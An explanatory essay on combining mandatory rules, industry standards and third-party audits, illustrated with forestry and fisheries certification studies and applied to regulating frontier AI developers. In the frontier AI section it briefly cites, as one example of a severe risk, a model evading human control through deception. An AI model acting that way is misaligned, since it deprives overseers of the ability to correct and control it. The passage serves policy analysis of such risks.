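# Mandatory rules, industry standards and third-party audits in frontier AI governance

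## Rules, standards and audits, and how to tell whether a mix works

Mandatory rules, industry standards and third-party audits are three ways to oversee companies whose work can harm outsiders. A mandatory rule is a legal duty that a public authority enforces with penalties. An industry standard is a written requirement drawn up by companies, an industry body or a private standards organisation. It binds a company only if a law, contract or membership requires the company to follow it. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor its customer checks the company against stated criteria. Forestry, fishing, chemicals and aviation have operated under various mixes of the three for decades, and legislators are now choosing a mix for the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

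Suppose a factory plates metal parts with chromium and lets its rinse water run into a river. Under a mandatory rule, the legislature or an environment agency sets a limit on chromium, the agency's inspectors sample the water, and the agency or a court fines the factory if it exceeds the limit. Under an industry standard, the platers' trade association writes a code for handling rinse water. The factory mostly checks itself, and the association's heaviest sanction is expulsion, although a customer who wrote the code into a contract can also cancel its orders. In an audit, the auditor inspects the factory against criteria that somebody else wrote and reports the findings. The auditor cannot fine the factory, so any consequences come from readers of the report who have power over the factory, such as the agency, a customer or an insurer.

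The factory's own staff make a first-party check when they sample the rinse water. A car maker that buys the parts makes a second-party check when it sends its own engineer, and an outside auditor makes a third-party check. If the auditor then formally states that the factory meets the standard, that statement is a certification. Auditors also need oversight, because the factory often chooses and pays its own. Accreditation is the approval and supervision of auditors by a higher body. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that sets standards for timber and also "certifies the certifiers".

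### What a rule can demand

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides the factory's work into planning, acting and output, and matches a type of legal rule to each. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls "technology-based", governs what the factory does, for example by requiring a particular filter. A performance-based rule governs output, for example by limiting chromium per litre, and lets the factory choose how to comply. A management-based rule governs planning. The factory must find out where chromium could escape, write its own plan for preventing that, train its staff and keep records, but the law doesn't specify the preventive measures. The US Department of Agriculture adopted rules of this kind for meat and poultry in 1996. Each processor must identify the points in production where it can control contamination, set its own limit at each point and record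 whether it stays within that limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but the processor doesn't need approval in advance.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on the industry. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, performance-based rules work well. If the companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, the government can pick a good technology and prescribe it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, because the company then knows far more about its own risks than the regulator could afford to learn.

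Knowing more doesn't give the company a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer model this problem. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's private gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning. Without a regulator, the company plans if the expected value E(*M*) exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is positive. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million. Then E(*M*) is $100,000, and the company plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose a regulator can force the company to carry out whatever it finds, and there is a further 10% chance that it finds a measure that costs it $2 million and benefits only the public. E(*M*) drops to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not planning.

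Requiring companies to carry out their plans without requiring them to make plans can leave everyone knowing less than before. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases need both duties, each with its own penalty. A company will carry out a loss-making plan only if the loss is smaller than the expected penalty for shelving it, which depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught.

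A Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals requires large users to write a reduction plan but not to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but the data are self-reported, and a facility could be counted after carrying out only a few of its projects.

Another difficulty with management-based rules is that somebody must judge the plans. If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, neither the factory nor the inspector can be sure what counts, but spelling everything out removes the flexibility that justified the approach. Expertise is also scarce. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the plans. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies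 for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Enforced self-regulation and the enforcement pyramid

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stricter variant of the management-based rule to control corporate crime, which criminal justice had failed to do. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) worked the idea out in full in *Responsive Regulation*. The plating factory would write its own rules for chromium, fitted to its own tanks and drains. The agency would approve them or send them back as too weak, and public interest groups could comment. A compliance group inside the factory would do most of the inspecting, while government inspectors checked that the group was independent and tough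 enough. The state could then punish a breach of the approved rules as an offence. This is a form of co-regulation, in which the state sets duties and industry helps write the detailed means of meeting them.

The argument for using a company's own inspectors is that they can find things outsiders cannot. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a quality manager at a drug company who suspected his laboratory of marking weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength samples into its work to see whether the staff would report them. A government inspector had no legal authority to do that. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that companies more capable of regulating themselves "are not necessarily more willing" to do it. They would make the compliance director criminally liable for failing to tell the agency whenever management overrules the compliance group.

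Ayres and Braithwaite's other lasting contribution is the enforcement pyramid, which ranks sanctions from mild and frequent at the base to severe and rare at the top. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the factory's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the factory resists and back down when it cooperates. A second pyramid applies to the whole industry and runs from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed state rules, with automatic punishment at the peak.

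The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closure can hardly ever use it. The factory's owner knows that no agency will put hundreds of people out of work over a late report, so the threat does not deter small offences. Intermediate steps also discourage delay. If resisting brings no extra penalty, a sensible owner will haggle for as long as possible to postpone the expense of compliance.

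Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction, the more of the regulator's work will consist of persuasion at the base. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster with enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping oil production, that almost never used them. The study acknowledges that its data could not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals. A count of sanctions also cannot show whether an agency leaves its big sanction unused because the threat works or because the agency has grown too friendly with the industry. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will capture and corrupt any regulation that involves only the state and business, so a third party, such as a union or a citizens' group, has to take part.

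Gunningham and Sinclair, who are broadly sympathetic to the pyramid, say gradual escalation is wrong in two situations. The first is when there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophic or irreversible damage, because starting gently is too dangerous. The second is when the regulator gets only one chance to influence the company, because escalation needs repeated dealings.

### How instruments help or hinder one another

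Most regimes combine instruments, but combining them does not always improve results. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Designing Smart Regulation*, a condensed chapter from a 1998 book by Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, sorts combinations into those that are inherently complementary, those that are inherently counterproductive and those whose result depends on the setting.

One instrument supports another when the law sets a minimum standard and a voluntary scheme rewards companies for exceeding it. Gunningham and Sinclair give the example of the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency encouraged firms to cut toxic releases voluntarily while the existing legal limits stayed in force. Firms that ignored the programme still had to meet those limits, so they could not take advantage of the volunteers' cuts by polluting more. If a voluntary scheme aims only for the level the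 law already requires, Gunningham and Sinclair call the combination duplicative at best.

A pollution tax and a mandatory filter show how one instrument can undermine another. Suppose the plating factory can remove a kilogram of chromium for $10, while its neighbour upstream needs $100. Under a tax of $50 per kilogram, the factory cleans up and the neighbour pays the tax, so the reduction happens where it is cheapest. If both must also install the same filter, the neighbour has to spend the $100 anyway, which defeats the purpose of the tax. Gunningham and Sinclair accept that a limit for every site may be worth the lost efficiency where the pollution does its damage locally. They usually avoid the conflict by holding one instrument in reserve and using it only if the other misses a target set beforehand.

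### Three meanings of "worked"

Gunningham and Sinclair also say that the 33/50 combination brought improvements that neither instrument would have produced alone. Showing this requires knowing what would have happened to the same companies or sites without the scheme. People often claim success on much weaker evidence, and may mean only that firms joined, that firms complied, or that harm fell. Coglianese and Lazer reserve "effectiveness" for the effect on the social goal, which is what matters to the people affected.

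A scheme can have full membership and full compliance without reducing pollution. If ten factories each release 40 kilograms of chromium a year and all join a scheme with a limit of 50 kilograms per factory, membership and compliance are both 100%, but the river is no cleaner. A stricter limit can even increase pollution, a point that Ayres and Braithwaite take from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose ten factories each release 100 kilograms. With a limit of 50, nine comply and one risks the fine, so the river receives 550 kilograms. With a limit of 20, compliance becomes so expensive that only four factories comply, and the river receives 680 kilograms.

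Voluntary schemes have a self-selection problem. The companies that join differ from those that stay out, often in ways that affect how much harm they cause. In a hypothetical industry of twenty plating works, ten have modern equipment and ten have old. Before a certification scheme opens, each modern works releases 50 kilograms of pollutant a year and each old one releases 100. Eight modern works and two old ones then join the scheme. Over the same period, a cheaper chemical lets every works cut its annual releases by 10 kilograms, and membership cuts each member's releases by a further 5.

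| Average release per works (kg a year) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members (8 modern, 2 old) | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Ten non-members (2 modern, 8 old) | 90 | 80 | −10 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards, 45 kilograms against 80, gives an effect of 35 kilograms, which is seven times the scheme's real effect. Following only the members over time gives 15 kilograms, three times the real effect.

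Matching compares each member with a non-member that resembles it. Modern members now release 35 kilograms and modern non-members 40, while old members release 85 and old non-members 90, so members release 5 kilograms less in both cases. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members, which gives 15 minus 10, or 5 again. The subtraction removes both the advantage members started with and the effect of the cheaper chemical.

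Both methods can fail at once. Suppose the members had ordered better filters before anyone thought of the scheme, and the extra 5 kilograms came entirely from those filters. The scheme's true effect is then zero, but both methods still give 5. Matching corrects only for recorded differences, and nobody recorded the orders. Difference-in-differences assumes that members and non-members would have followed parallel paths without the scheme, but the new filters would have made their paths diverge anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that they would have continued to. A compulsory rule can also leave researchers without a comparison group. If a law covers every works on the river, they have to look to another jurisdiction. If it exempts smaller works, they can use those just below the size threshold.

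### Frontier developers and the harms at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each law sets its own threshold for who counts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples are enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception.

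"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice during testing. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly to people who will remove the safeguards. The paper argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough and calls for government intervention, which is notable because its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

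Frontier AI is the hard case under Coglianese and Lazer's test. A regulator can't easily measure the harm, because there is nothing to sample before a catastrophe happens, and can't prescribe a technology that will stay current. Evaluating the rules is also difficult, because matching and difference-in-differences can show very little when there are only a handful of companies and the harm is very rare. Developers already publish safety frameworks, which say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. A law requiring such plans would be management-based regulation.

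*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly that. It proposes that legislators start mostly with broad principles, that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers meet them, that regulators' expertise be built up urgently, and that specific rules follow as knowledge improves. The paper lists the assumptions behind this recommendation, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators, who know too little to write detailed rules, can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The meat inspectors' experience is a reason to doubt the last assumption, and the paper accepts that relying more on specific rules might be preferable if its assumptions are wrong.

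## Forestry: compulsory management plans and voluntary certification

Logging offers unusually good evidence on combining public rules with private audits, because satellites record forest loss whether or not anyone reports it. Researchers can compare logging sites with a state-approved management plan, sites that also have a private certificate, and sites that have neither.

### How the FSC certifies a forest

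The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro ended without a treaty against tropical deforestation. A year later, conservation groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to pursue the same goal through the market. The reasoning, as Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) explain in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, is that buyers and lenders who can recognise well-managed timber can pay more for it or boycott the rest, which gives loggers a reason to improve even where the government is too weak to make them.

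The FSC is an association whose members make the rules. They sit in three chambers, for economic, environmental and social interests, and each chamber holds a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and the global South each hold half the votes. Neither timber companies nor environmental groups can therefore pass a standard by themselves.

The standard is based on ten principles, which cover subjects such as workers' rights, indigenous people's rights, environmental impact and monitoring. More than two dozen countries have added national indicators that adapt the requirements to local conditions. A logging company that wants a certificate hires and pays a certifying body, whose auditors check the forest and the company's records against the standard. If they find shortcomings, they issue "corrective action requests" listing the changes the company has to make.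 The certificate lasts five years, but the auditors return every year, and the company can lose it if it leaves problems uncorrected. To be accredited, the certifying body has to follow the FSC's procedures. Sawmills and traders need a separate certificate for tracking the wood after it leaves the forest.

The first of the FSC's ten principles is compliance with the law, so part of an auditor's job is to check whether the company obeys the state's forest rules. This matters in countries that have good rules but few inspectors.

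Industry-led rivals appeared because some timber companies wanted a label without sharing control of the standard. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes how this happened in Chile. When American retailers asked for more sustainable wood, Chile's main forestry trade association responded by developing a national standard, CERTFOR, with several quasi-governmental agencies. It was meant to show that industry could regulate itself, and civil society had no part in writing the rules. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an international umbrella body for national schemes, later endorsed it.

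CERTFOR and the FSC had similar written requirements. Both prohibited companies from turning natural forest into plantations, and both required third-party monitoring. The FSC also restricted certificates for plantations that had already replaced natural forest. Environmental groups called CERTFOR the weaker standard, but the texts alone don't show which one protected more forest.

### The Congo Basin: plans first, audits on top

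In Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Gabon and the Central African Republic, the state owns most of the forest and leases it to logging companies as concessions, usually for 15 to 30 years. All four countries require a management plan for each concession. In the Central African Republic, a public body drafts the plan. In the other three, the company writes its own plan to a national standard, and the forest administration approves it or sends it back. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed as a way to control corporate crime.

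To write the plan, the company first takes an inventory of its trees. It then divides the concession into zones for timber, conservation and the villages inside its boundaries. It splits the timber zone into annual cutting areas, so that loggers cut each area only once every 25 to 30 years. The plan should also cover the layout of logging tracks and the closing of old ones, because abandoned tracks let in farmers, hunters and illegal loggers.

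The law gives companies three years to produce the plan and lets them cut timber in the meantime. But approval came an average of nine years after the logging permit, and only 5% of concessions had an approved plan within three years. Approval didn't guarantee that the plan was good or that the company would follow it. The delays were bad regulation, but they helped researchers, because for years some concessions had plans while others under the same legal duty did not.

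Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, used satellite maps to measure how much forest each concession lost between 2000 and 2010. They used ten characteristics, such as size, slope, and distance from roads and settlements, to match concessions that had approved plans with active concessions that had none.

The comparison concessions lost an average of 921 hectares of forest each. The 60 matched concessions whose plans were approved between 2000 and 2005 lost an average of 681 hectares less, a reduction of 74%. A second satellite dataset gave almost the same percentage. The 61 concessions whose plans were approved between 2006 and 2010 showed no statistically significant difference from their matches.

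Tritsch and colleagues expected this delay. A plan approved in 2008 could affect only the last two years of a decade's deforestation, and many of its measures, such as leaving logged areas to recover, take effect slowly. But the same pattern would appear if the companies that obtained approval first were better run. Matching could not rule this out, because the data did not reliably measure a company's finances, its readiness to carry out a plan or the quality of local government.

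As a check, the researchers ran a difference-in-differences comparison of the 1990s and the 2000s. Deforestation still fell more in the concessions with early plans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison did show a larger fall in the concessions with later plans, where the main method had detected no effect. Tritsch and colleagues prefer the main method because some concessions were not yet active in the 1990s and the satellite images from that decade are poorer. These reasons are reasonable, but the early-plan result deserves less confidence than the 74% suggests because it weakens under the stricter test.

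The best supporting evidence comes from where the forest survived. The study sampled 160,000 small squares of forest inside the concessions. Squares in concessions with early plans were 69% less likely to lose their trees near earlier clearings and 57% less likely near settlements, but there was no difference far from both. This pattern would be expected if companies were closing old logging tracks and staying out of areas they had already logged. The evidence would be stronger if remote forest had been under much pressure. Even without a plan, only about 0.25% of remote squares lost their trees, so a plan could have prevented little loss there.

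Twenty-five concessions also had an FSC certificate by 2010. They avoided 514 hectares of deforestation, compared with 1,107 hectares lost in comparison concessions without plans. Tritsch and colleagues report this as a 48% reduction, though their hectare figures give 46%, and the result is significant only at the looser 10% level. All 25 already had an approved plan, most from before 2005, so this comparison mixes the effects of the certificate and the plan. The researchers found no significant difference between certified concessions and those that had only a plan.

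That result is disappointing for the auditors, since outside checks should matter most where the ministry can't tell whether a company follows its plan. But it doesn't show that the audits were useless, because the oldest certificates were five years old and, with 25 certified concessions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Tritsch and colleagues advise caution about this comparison.

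Brandt and colleagues (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about the plans. In the Republic of Congo, they found more deforestation in concessions with plans than in similar concessions without them. They traced the difference to higher timber production, which foreign capital and international demand had encouraged in the six concessions with plans. Karsenty and colleagues disputed the finding in 2017, and Brandt and colleagues replied the following year. The larger study covers four countries and many more concessions, which is a reason to give it more weight on the average effect. But Brandt and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because a company with the money and staff to write a good plan may also have the money to log faster. In Cameroon, however, Cerutti and colleagues (2017) found that plans reduced the volume of timber that companies cut, and with it the carbon emissions from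 logging.

Even if the 74% figure is right, it covers only concessions that got a plan approved early. The law also applied to all the companies that logged for years without a plan, so the figure doesn't measure the law's effect. A legislature that requires plans without providing the capacity to review them promptly should expect a smaller effect.

### Chile: three private schemes compared

By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation in Chile was companies replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. The state did little to stop them. A law to protect native forest spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007, and in the meantime three private schemes tried to end the practice: the FSC, CERTFOR and the Joint Solutions Project. The Joint Solutions Project began with a campaign against the timber companies. In 2002, ForestEthics took out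 an advertisement in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, then helped bring the two sides together, and in 2003 Chile's two largest forestry companies promised ten environmental groups that they would stop clearing natural forest on their land.

Heilmayr and Lambin matched properties inside the schemes with similar properties outside them, and compared how the rate of conversion changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. Across all three schemes, membership cut the annual rate by 0.34 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±0.29. The study's headline figure, a reduction of 2–23%, comes from this estimate. The range expresses uncertainty about the average effect, and the effects of individual schemes differed considerably.

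Properties with only an FSC certificate reduced conversion by 0.87 percentage points a year, and those covered only by the campaigners' agreement, the Joint Solutions Project, reduced it by 0.51. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect. In direct comparisons, Heilmayr and Lambin found that CERTFOR did worse than both other schemes. Since all three prohibited the same conduct, the wording of the ban can't explain much of the gap. CERTFOR also involved outsiders the least. Heilmayr and Lambin consider this consistent with the idea that collaboration improves results, but say that three schemes are too few to establish cause.

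The overall result is less secure than the FSC result. A single company often owned many properties, so its decisions could affect all of them at once. When the researchers allowed for this, a result as large as theirs could have arisen by chance 17% of the time. Another version of the analysis, which accounted for company characteristics, found a clear effect, though only on a small part of the sample. The FSC and Joint Solutions results held in all three versions of the main analysis.

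The schemes also saved little forest in absolute terms. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the schemes conserved 3,820 hectares, whereas owners of the properties in the study converted 124,000 hectares to plantations between 1986 and 2011. Because the schemes prohibited conversion altogether, these figures are far from full compliance. However, they understate compliance because the second measurement period began before most of the agreements did.

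Joining several schemes brought no extra benefit. In some comparisons, properties with only an FSC certificate did better than those that also belonged to the Joint Solutions Project. At the national level, however, the schemes may have strengthened one another. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that competition from the FSC led CERTFOR to adopt clearer limits on clearing natural forest. The two largest companies first backed CERTFOR but later sought FSC certificates after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR. A stricter standard can evidently lead its rivals to tighten their rules, provided that buyers and campaigners know the difference between them.

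### Mexico, Kalimantan, Peru and Sweden

Mexico requires a permit and a management plan for commercial logging, but between 2001 and 2012 the agency that monitored compliance had too little money and staff. Government agencies saw FSC certification as a way to make up for this shortage and offered incentives to join. Blackman and colleagues studied 3,010 forest units over that period, 64 of which were certified at some point. They compared each unit's certified years with its uncertified years, while allowing for changes that affected every forest, such as timber prices. They ran this comparison on the full sample, a matched sample of 205 units, and the certified units alone.

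The researchers found no significant effect of certification on deforestation in any version of the analysis. Most estimates showed slightly more clearing under certification, but this could be due to chance. They also found no effect when they looked separately at northern and southern Mexico, or at individual years before and after certification.

There was little deforestation to reduce, since the average forest unit lost only 0.1 per cent of its area each year, about 3.6 hectares. The margin of error around the matched estimate also includes a fall of roughly a quarter, as large as any in Chile's range. The statistical difference between Mexico and Chile is therefore smaller than the headline findings suggest.

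Another explanation is that early promoters of the FSC in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed, so owners were often certified for what they were doing anyway. In 2014, Blackman and two other colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 corrective action requests to 35 Mexican forests and found that most dealt with minor procedural matters. This may be a local problem, since Newsom and Hewitt (2005) found that most requests to 129 certified forests in 21 countries required real changes on the ground. Certification may also have reduced the thinning and damage of standing forest, which Blackman and colleagues could not measure.

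The result was more favourable in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched 67 villages overlapping four certified concessions to 33 villages in uncertified ones. They had data for 2000, 2006 and 2008, and most of the certificates dated from around 2006, so they could test whether the trend in forest cover improved more in the certified villages once certification began.

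It improved by about 5 percentage points more. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 2.9 points, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. Certified villages also reported less air pollution and respiratory illness. But gaps inside the forest grew, with about 3.8 square kilometres more "perforated" forest in the average certified village. Miteva and colleagues attribute this to selective logging, in which companies cut individual trees and leave the rest standing. Measuring only total forest cover would not have revealed this damage.

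The sample was effectively smaller than the number of villages, because only four companies held the certificates. If one of them was unusually careful, all of its villages would benefit. The data also covered only about two years after certification. Indonesia already had rules that fixed the size of the trees companies could cut and required replanting where too few trees grew back, but the state enforced them poorly. FSC auditors may have made companies follow these rules, although Miteva and colleagues say their data can't identify the mechanism.

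Peru's government was more active. It auctioned most of its Amazon logging concessions between 2002 and 2004, and a public inspectorate later visited 64% of them and found irregularities in most of those it visited. In the regions studied, 45% of concessions were cancelled or went inactive after the inspectorate opened proceedings between 2006 and 2013. *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 certified concessions with 481 uncertified ones, using annual data from 1986 to 2018. Forest loss had followed similar paths in the two groups before certification, which makes the comparison more credible.

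Certification reduced the annual rate of forest loss by an estimated 0.048 percentage points (standard error 0.026), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.073 points or more, so it would probably have missed a real effect of the size it estimated. The results do suggest that any benefit was small.

Rico-Straffon and colleagues also measured the effect of state-granted logging concessions without certification. These areas lost about 0.045 percentage points less forest a year than similar forest outside the concessions, probably because companies with long-term rights kept other people out during a surge of clearing around 2005. The estimate is almost identical to the one for the FSC, but it is statistically significant because the sample was much larger. It shrank and lost its significance when the researchers used a different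 satellite dataset, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

Nordén, Coria and Villalobos (2015) studied compliance with the law in Sweden rather than deforestation. Blackman and colleagues report that the study used official inspection data and found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced breaches of the rules protecting areas of high conservation value. The data covered a single period, so they could not show whether certified owners had behaved differently before certification. Even so, an audit that first tests compliance with the law ought to reduce breaches, and the study found no sign of a reduction.

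### What the state contributed

| Place | Finding on certification | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Congo Basin | Less deforestation than without a plan, no clear gain over a plan alone | Required and approved plans, usually years late |
| Chile | Less conversion under the FSC, no significant effect of CERTFOR | Passed no native forest law until 2007; agencies helped create CERTFOR |
| Mexico | No detectable effect | Required permits and plans, monitored them weakly, encouraged certification |
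| Kalimantan | More forest cover, at the 10% level | Leased the concessions and set logging rules, enforced them poorly |
| Peru | No significant effect | Leased the concessions, inspected most and closed many |
| Sweden | No reduction in breaches | Set conservation rules and inspected forests |

State capacity doesn't clearly explain these results. Certification didn't do well in Mexico, where the monitoring agency was short of money, which suggests that it doesn't work mainly by replacing a weak state. But it doesn't seem to need a strong state either, since the FSC didn't struggle in Chile, where the native forest law was stalled in parliament for most of the period. Some of the contrast between countries may also be noise, because the studies differ so much in size and outcome.

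Part of the difference probably comes from who joined. Chile's private schemes took in properties that had been losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole, because campaigners targeted the largest timber companies. Mexico's early certificates went to forests that were already in good condition. This explanation is incomplete, since Chile's FSC properties started with a better record than members of the other schemes and still improved the most. But a voluntary scheme can't prevent much harm if only careful companies join it, and campaigners or buyers sometimes got less careful ones to join.

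*Effectiveness and synergies of policy instruments for land use governance in tropical regions* (Lambin et al., 2014) discusses how policies can complement, substitute for or weaken one another. The Congo Basin comes closest to a complementary design. The law requires every company to write a plan, the ministry approves it, and an FSC auditor checks each year whether the company follows it. However, the measured benefit came with the plan and its approval, and researchers could not detect any from the audits. In Mexico, the government hoped that certification would substitute for inspections it couldn't afford, but there is no evidence that certification reduced deforestation.

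Governments granted the logging rights in the Congo Basin, Kalimantan and Peru, and public forest law applied to certified and uncertified companies alike. Studies of the six cases therefore estimate what a private audit adds to what the state already does, not what certification would achieve without a state. The estimates ranged from no detectable effect to a moderate improvement.

### Laws that make use of private audits

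In all six places, a company could refuse an FSC audit without breaking the law. In 2009, Indonesia introduced a compulsory legality system for its timber trade, known by its Indonesian initials, SVLK. Forest concessions and wood processors must pass audits by accredited private bodies, so the system can reach companies that would never have volunteered for an audit. Exporters also need a document showing that their wood is legal. The government sets the criteria, and independent monitors from civil society can challenge an auditor's findings.

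Importing countries can also create demand for audits by penalizing buyers of illegal timber. In 2008, Congress extended the US Lacey Act, a 1900 law that originally dealt with illegally taken wildlife, to cover timber. The Act prohibits trade in wood harvested in breach of the law of its country of origin, and the penalty depends partly on whether the importer took due care. A private certificate can help to show due care, but it gives the importer no immunity if the wood turns out to be illegal. Importers therefore have a reason to check the evidence behind a certificate, which ordinary customers seldom have.

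The European Union's Timber Regulation, which has applied since 2013, also prohibits illegal timber. It requires whoever first sells the wood in the EU to find out where it came from, assess the risk that it is illegal and reduce that risk. Companies may take certification into account when they assess the risk, but a certificate does not release them from these duties. Timber counts as legal, however, if it has an export licence issued under an agreement between the EU and the producing country. Indonesia began issuing such licences in 2016, on the basis of its compulsory audits. An Indonesian auditor's work can therefore satisfy a European legal requirement, because the EU and Indonesia have agreed on the system behind it.

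The EU adopted a broader Deforestation Regulation in 2023 to replace the Timber Regulation. It covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. Companies must show that the goods were legally produced and did not come from land deforested after 2020, and must supply the coordinates of the land. Certificates again count only as evidence in the company's own assessment. The EU postponed these duties in 2024 and again in December 2025. Under the December 2025 change, they start on 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and on 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. Once the new rules apply, an Indonesian licence will still prove that timber is legal, but the importer will need separate evidence that nobody cleared the forest to produce it.

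## Fisheries: certification that depends on state catch limits

A fishing company has much less control over its fish than a logging company has over the trees in its own concession, because other boats, often from other countries, catch from the same stock (a population that scientists and managers treat as one unit). If those boats take too much, the careful company's catch shrinks too. The total catch therefore has to be limited, and normally only governments can impose a limit on every boat.

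The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs the best-known certification scheme for wild-caught fish. The conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded the MSC in 1997 (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013, *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*). By the end of 2012 the scheme had 183 certified fisheries. As in the FSC's scheme, a private standard-setter writes the requirements and separate companies audit the fisheries.

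### How the MSC certifies a fishery

The Marine Stewardship Council's *How the MSC Fisheries Standard Works* sets out the standard's three principles. Fishing must leave enough fish for the stock to stay productive indefinitely. It must also leave other species and their habitats healthy. The fishery's management must be effective, comply with the law and adapt when conditions change.

Certifiers score each fishery on 28 performance indicators under these principles. A score of 80 represents global best practice and 100 is state of the art. To be certified, a fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle.

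This allows a conditional pass. Suppose a principle had four equally weighted indicators, and a fishery scored 60, 80, 90 and 95. Its average would be 81.25, so it would pass on the "condition" that it raise the 60 to 80, typically within five years. It could sell its fish under the MSC's blue label in the meantime. If it scored 60, 80, 80 and 80, its average would be 75 and it would fail.

A fishery usually starts with a confidential pre-assessment to find out whether a full assessment is worth paying for. Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues (2012), in *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, report that 447 fisheries had applied for a pre-assessment since 1997 and that 55% of them were advised not to continue. A fishery that continues chooses and pays a certifier. Christian and colleagues cite the MSC's estimate that this cost most fisheries $15,000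 to $120,000 at the time. According to ISEAL (2022), an umbrella body for sustainability standards, two outside experts review the scores. A certificate lasts five years, with an audit every year.

The payment arrangement has drawn criticism from the start. In *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis*, Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues (2010) pointed out that a lenient certifier can expect more work, because every certified fishery needs annual audits. Froese and Proelss (2012) read more than 100 assessments and related documents for *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* and had the impression that assessors bent the rules for their clients. They did not measure this, but researchers have tested the same suspicion experimentally with auditors in other industries.

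The MSC has a financial interest too. Companies pay it a fee to use the label, and Christian and colleagues found that these fees grew from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49% in 2011. Assurance Services International (ASI), a private company incorporated in Germany, accredits and supervises the certifiers. Froese and Proelss note that the German government had created no public supervision of this work.

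### What the certifier takes from the state

A certifier judges stock assessments, quotas and monitoring (including observers on boats) that come mostly from public authorities. It doesn't count the fish or set the catch limit itself. In the north-east Atlantic, the stock assessments come from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body that advises governments on how much to catch.

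The benchmark for most assessments is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can supply indefinitely. The stock size that produces this yield is written *B*<sub>MSY</sub> and is typically 20–50% of its unfished level. *F*<sub>MSY</sub> is the rate of fishing that keeps the stock near *B*<sub>MSY</sub>. Managers also set a much lower limit for stock size, below which the stock may no longer produce enough young.

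The MSC expects a stock to fluctuate around *B*<sub>MSY</sub> or to be recovering towards it, and refuses to certify any stock below its lower limit. The certifier can use the limit managers have set, or half of *B*<sub>MSY</sub> if nobody has worked one out for that stock.

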